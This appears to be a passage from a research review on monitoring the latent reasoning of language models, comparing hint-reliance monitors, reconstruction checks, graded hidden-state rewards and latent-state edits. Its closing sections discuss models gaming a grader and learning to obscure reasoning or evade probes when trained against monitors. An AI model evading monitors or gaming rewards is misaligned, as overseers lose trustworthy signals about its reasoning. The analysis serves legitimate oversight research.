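CODI and SIM-CoT made poor use of hints at first. A correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy on arithmetic from 55.5% to 30.7%. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all the models to exploit hints. This raised accuracy with a hint above 93% and lowered arithmetic accuracy without a hint by at most 2.4 points. They then compared several monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case where the model relied on the hint than to a random case where it didn't, which is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses.

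| What the monitor uses (arithmetic) | Single pass | Written steps | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer matches the hint | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Question and visible output | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Question, output and top tokens of each latent state | – | – | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Question, output and steps from SIM-CoT's decoder | – | – | – | 0.83 |
| Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

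(These values come from subtracting the reported changes from the scores on a second dataset, so they may be off by 0.01.)

Written steps help because reliance often leaves a contradiction in the text. The answer conflicted with the last equation in 79% of cases with reliance and 4% of cases without it. One chain calculates 16 / 20 × 100 = 80 but gives 60 as the answer. For the latent models, the top tokens from vocabulary projection recover most of this advantage.

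SIM-CoT's own decoder does worse, although it was trained to produce the written steps. For the problem about Janet's ducks, it produces the correct 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18, but also 16 − 9 = 7 (twice), 16 × 2 = 32 and 24 − 8 = 16. A monitor can't easily tell which of these steps led to the answer.

Step-level supervision therefore didn't make the model easier to monitor on arithmetic. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, SIM-CoT was harder to monitor than CODI. A probe on the hidden states at the answer scored about 0.78 for SIM-CoT and 0.91 for CODI on one set of questions, and 0.53 and 0.74 on a second set. SIM-CoT's decoder had also stopped producing anything relevant. For example, when asked where the US keeps its gold reserve, the model answered correctly, but its decoder produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house."

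Much of the detectable signal seems to have little to do with reasoning. The model in the single-pass column has no intermediate steps, yet a monitor that reads only its question and answer scores 0.87. A model that gives the correct answer because of the hint would usually have got the problem wrong without it, so a monitor can do well by judging how hard the problem is. The probe on the hidden states may also rely partly on difficulty.

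The latent states contain some of the signal. On arithmetic, when Ferreira and colleagues restricted the monitors to the reasoning itself, a probe on the latent states beat a monitor that read the states' top tokens. They also cite a 2026 study by Ramjee, in which a probe on the latent states of a Coconut-style model with a planted backdoor detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked fine. Their own evidence comes from one 1-billion-parameter base model that they trained to rely on hints, so it's unclear how well it applies to models that pick up such habits without being trained to.

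### Rebuilding the question

*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* proposes a check that needs no labels. If a latent state has kept the constraints in the question, the model should be able to rebuild the question from it. For each problem, the method, called ReLAT, does the following:

1. The model produces 16 latent vectors, each an average of token embeddings weighted by the model's own probabilities.
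2. The same model tries to predict each token of the question from these vectors and the correct earlier tokens.
3. The error updates a small set of add-on weights, and the first two steps repeat until there have been 16 updates.
4. The model answers the question, and the program resets the weights before the next problem.

This test checks for less than a decoded step does. Latent vectors that copied "10 minutes, 3 crosswords, 5 minutes, 8 sudokus" would pass even if the model hadn't multiplied anything. The paper describes passing as necessary but not sufficient for correct reasoning, and even "necessary" seems too strong. A state that holds 30 and 40 is enough to compute the final sum, but nobody could tell from the 30 whether Carmen spent 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords or 6 minutes on each of 5. Good states late in a calculation may fail the test because they have dropped details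 that no longer matter.

ReLAT also doesn't check the states behind the answer. According to its algorithm, the model uses the updated weights to generate the answer from the question, and the 16 vectors are not part of the input. The prompt for maths problems also asks the model to reason step by step in text.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, ReLAT scored 73.3% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a maths competition, compared with 56.7% for an earlier latent method. There are only 30 problems, so this is 22 correct answers instead of 17. The paper also compared four learning rates on the same problems. Scores ranged from 53.3% to 73.3%, and the main result is the highest.

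A control run that rebuilt the question without using latent vectors solved 50.0% of the 2025 problems, compared with 63.3% for ReLAT. The latent vectors may therefore contribute something, though the difference is four problems. The experiments measure accuracy after the updates, but an overseer would also need to know whether a high reconstruction error predicts a wrong answer.

### Grading each loop of a recurrent-depth model

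Ren (2025), in *LSRL*, used decoded hidden states as a source of rewards. LSRL stands for Latent-State Supervised Reinforcement Learning, and it works on Huginn, the 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model that Geiping and colleagues trained. Ren ran Huginn with eight loops and trained it on 500 GSM8K problems:

1. For each problem, the model generates eight solutions.
2. The program decodes the hidden state after each loop into a passage of text, so every solution comes with eight snapshots.
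3. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, grades each snapshot for the quality of its reasoning ($q_k$) and for progress towards a solution ($p_k$). The program rescales both grades to between 0 and 1 within the group.
4. Training strengthens the solutions whose total reward is above the group's average.

The total reward is

$$R = 0.7\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] + 0.3\sum_{k=1}^{8} 0.99^{\,k-1}\,\frac{q_k + p_k}{2}$$

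As Ren's formula is written, the snapshots can contribute up to 2.3 and a correct answer only 0.7, although Ren describes the weights as favouring the outcome. A wrong solution with well-graded snapshots could therefore score higher than a correct one with poorly graded snapshots.

| Huginn version | Loops | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 8 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 24.1% |
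| Reward for the answer only | 8 | 14.5% | 6.3% | 24.6% |
| LSRL | 8 | 17.8% | 6.9% | 26.1% |
| No reinforcement learning | 32 | 24.9% | 11.2% | 28.0% |

Grading the snapshots raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.2 points over the answer reward alone, or about 42 of 1,319 problems. LSRL closed a little over a third of the gap to the model with 32 loops, so Ren is generous to describe it as approaching that model. With four loops instead of eight, LSRL scored 8.6% and the untrained version 8.4%. Ren suspects the states after so few loops contain too little reasoning to grade.

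In LSRL, each snapshot is an attempt at the whole solution, and no loop is assigned a particular step. In one problem, John cuts 30 trees into 25 planks each, makes tables from 15 planks each, sells the tables for $300 each and pays $3,000 for labour. After training, the first snapshot already contains the total of 750 planks. The third applies the $300 price to planks instead of tables and arrives at a profit of $222,000, and the eighth reaches the correct $12,000.

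Some of the graded reasoning may also happen in the text. Ren presents LSRL as removing the need for a chain of thought at test time, but in this example the model writes out four steps in its final output. When a snapshot is a long passage, each token can build on the ones before it, so a good grade doesn't show that the hidden state contained the solution before the model started writing.

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, similarly argue that reinforcement learning has failed to improve looped models because standard methods credit only the final latent state. Their method spreads the reward over the whole latent trajectory.

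### Predicting whether the answer is right

A trajectory can also be graded without decoding it. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a classifier directly on Huginn's hidden states to predict whether a trajectory's answer was correct. Huginn starts its loops from random noise, so the same question can produce different trajectories and answers. For each training problem, they sampled five trajectories and labelled each one by whether its answer was correct.

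With up to 32 loops as input, the classifier's AUROC was close to 1.0 on SVAMP's short arithmetic problems and about 0.8 on MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks. AUROC rose with more loops, then levelled off. The method uses the classifier as a reward model to favour trajectories more likely to be correct. Du and colleagues report significant accuracy gains on several kinds of task and say the classifier transfers between subjects.

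They explicitly define a latent trajectory as correct if it leads to a correct answer. For Carmen's problem, this label can differ from what an overseer wants to know.

| What the model does | Answer | Training label | Did it take the intended steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes 30, 40 and their sum | 70 | Correct | Yes |
| Pairs each crossword with a sudoku and adds the rest | 70 | Correct | No, but the reasoning is valid |
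| Guesses a typical total for such problems | 70 | Correct | No |
| Computes 30 and 40 but adds them wrongly | 60 | Incorrect | The first two |

A perfect classifier would give the guess a high score and a low one to the last trajectory, which contains two thirds of the intended solution. These scores work for choosing among answers, but they don't measure how the model reached an answer.

The high scores may also overstate how well the classifier separates good trajectories from bad ones on the same problem. If Huginn solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, a classifier could score well just by recognising the difficult problems, as with the hints. Each latent state in this set-up also includes a vector for every output token, so the classifier can use hidden states that already encode the answer.

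### Correcting the states before the model answers

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* claims that latent vectors are faithful, compressed encodings of reasoning steps, and uses this idea to improve the vectors while the model runs. Its evidence comes from structural, geometric and causal tests. The experiments used Coconut and CODI, with six latent vectors, to train Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 8 billion.

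The structural tests use 1,000 GSM8K training problems. For each step, the paper compares the hidden state at the end of the written step with an average of the latent vectors that a heuristic assigns to it. One measure is linear CKA, which is high when two sets of vectors have a similar geometric arrangement. The paper calculates it on 64 steps at a time, but the vectors have thousands of dimensions. With so few samples relative to dimensions, even unrelated random vectors can score close to 1, and the paper gives no baseline.

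A second measure uses a linear map trained to predict written steps from latent states. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. But hidden states at the ends of steps tend to be similar whatever the step contains, so a map that always output their average might produce part of this gain. The third measure, vocabulary projection, ranked a step's token first 38% of the time.

The main geometric test trains a small network to output an "energy" that falls from each state to the next. The energy fell at every step in 99.0% of chains. The paper interprets this as structured progress towards the answer, but a network trained to put states in order can succeed just by detecting each state's position in the chain.

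The causal tests change the latent states and count how many answers change:

| Change | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent states | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early state towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early state along the gradient for the target answer | 24.1% |
| Insert the latent states of another problem | 2.5% |

The paper concludes that early states are "causal hubs", yet keeping the first one prevents only 2.0 points of the 10.7-point drop. The truncation test also always removes later states first, so it doesn't compare early and late states on equal terms. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues, in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, found an intermediate result as late as the fifth of six latent vectors, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* often found the largest effects in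 the middle of the chain.

The inserted states are supposed to transfer a "reasoning plan" to the new problem. They moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, but rarely far enough to change its answer. The two targeted edits had much larger effects, which shows that editing an early state can steer the answer, but doesn't show that the model normally reasons with that state.

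For the corrections, the paper turns these tests into five small edits that don't retrain the model.

| Edit | Gain on GSM8K, in points |
|---|---|
| Move the last latent states towards the written step predicted by the linear map | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Rotate the second state towards the last latent state of a similar training problem | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Move the second state along the gradient for the correct answer | 0.4 to 1.8 |
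| Pull states towards an average of likely token embeddings | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Move states towards lower energy | 0.5 to 1.2 |

Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points in all 120 comparisons across the two training methods, three models and four datasets. The largest gain was for Coconut on Qwen, which rose from 50.4% to 52.2%, or about 24 more correct answers.

There are two reasons to be cautious about such regular gains. The paper reports that the size of each edit was chosen on a held-out validation set, but its best validation scores for Qwen with Coconut are identical to the GSM8K test scores, with and without each edit. This suggests the edits may have been tuned on the test problems. The same settings were used for the other models and datasets, so any such tuning would have affected those results less. The gradient edit also requires the correct answer, and the paper doesn't explain where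 that comes from at test time.

None of the edits identifies the step that went wrong. If the model had calculated 10 × 3 = 33 for Carmen's crosswords, rotating its second latent state towards the end of a similar problem wouldn't specifically restore the 30. The results don't include a run with random rotations of the same size, which would show whether the chosen direction matters. *Invariant Reasoning Directions in Latent Trajectories of Language Models* reports that unconstrained edits to latent states are sensitive to paraphrasing and the choice of checkpoint, so an edit that helps with one wording may not help with another.

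### Faithful encoding and shortcuts in the same model

The claim of faithful encoding is compatible with the evidence that latent models take shortcuts, because the structural tests measure whether the steps are present in the states, while the shortcut tests measure how the states affect the answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* provides evidence for both, including the finding that removing every latent state left about 89% of answers unchanged.

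Model size could explain why so few answers changed. Coconut's advantage over a single-pass baseline was also much smaller with larger models. A larger model can solve more grade-school problems in one pass, so it has less need for its latent states, even if they contain the right steps. If so, there is no conflict between the weak effects in larger models and the reports, mostly from GPT-2, of strong dependence on latent states in arithmetic.

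The task also matters. The clearest shortcuts occur on logic puzzles with two possible answers, while the structural tests use arithmetic, where an intermediate result such as 30 is useful and easy to recognise. Researchers could settle the question by running both kinds of test on one model and comparing the problems it can solve without latent states to the problems it can't. If the steps were equally readable in both groups, readability would be a poor guide to whether the answer depends on them.

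### When a probe becomes a training target

As a next step, the paper proposes using its tests as training signals. This could produce better latent states, but it would also weaken the tests as evidence. Suppose a probe usually recognises the crossword step in Carmen's problem but also accepts some states that don't contain it. Training that rewards a high probe score can raise the score either by making the model compute the step more often or by making it produce more of the states that the probe wrongly accepts.

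Step-level supervision already runs this risk when the decoder that checks the states is the one used in training, or one of the same kind, as with Chen and colleagues' probe. In Ferreira and colleagues' arithmetic test, the top tokens from the language-model head, which the reconstruction loss didn't train directly, were more useful to a monitor than the text from SIM-CoT's trained decoder. The decoder may just be a poor one, so this result doesn't show that the model had learned to fool it.

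The third snapshot of John's problem confuses planks with tables. Ren suspects that the grader, GPT-4.1-nano, sometimes overrates arithmetic with mismatched units, which lets the model "game" the reward. Ren also warns that the model might learn phrasing that the grader scores highly. After training, the snapshots read more like a clear solution, but the grader rewarded them for that. The higher accuracy on test problems is better evidence of improvement because it doesn't depend on the grades.

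Other evidence comes from outside latent reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Baker and colleagues and by Zolkowski and colleagues, as finding that training against a monitor can make a model obscure its written reasoning. They cite two others, by Gupta and Jenner and by Bailey and colleagues, as showing that probes on hidden states are vulnerable to similar evasion. They suggest reserving some latent states for direct supervision to make the model easier to monitor, but leave open whether latent states would still reveal reliance on hints under reinforcement learning, and which probes would still work. Nobody seems to have tested this by training a latent reasoner against one probe and checking it with another.

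It is safer to keep at least one test out of training. Jin and colleagues' experiment with targets for latent states comes close to this. Their edited ProsQA puzzles were not used in the loss, so the rise in responsiveness, unlike a lower loss on the targets, is evidence that the model changed how it answers.
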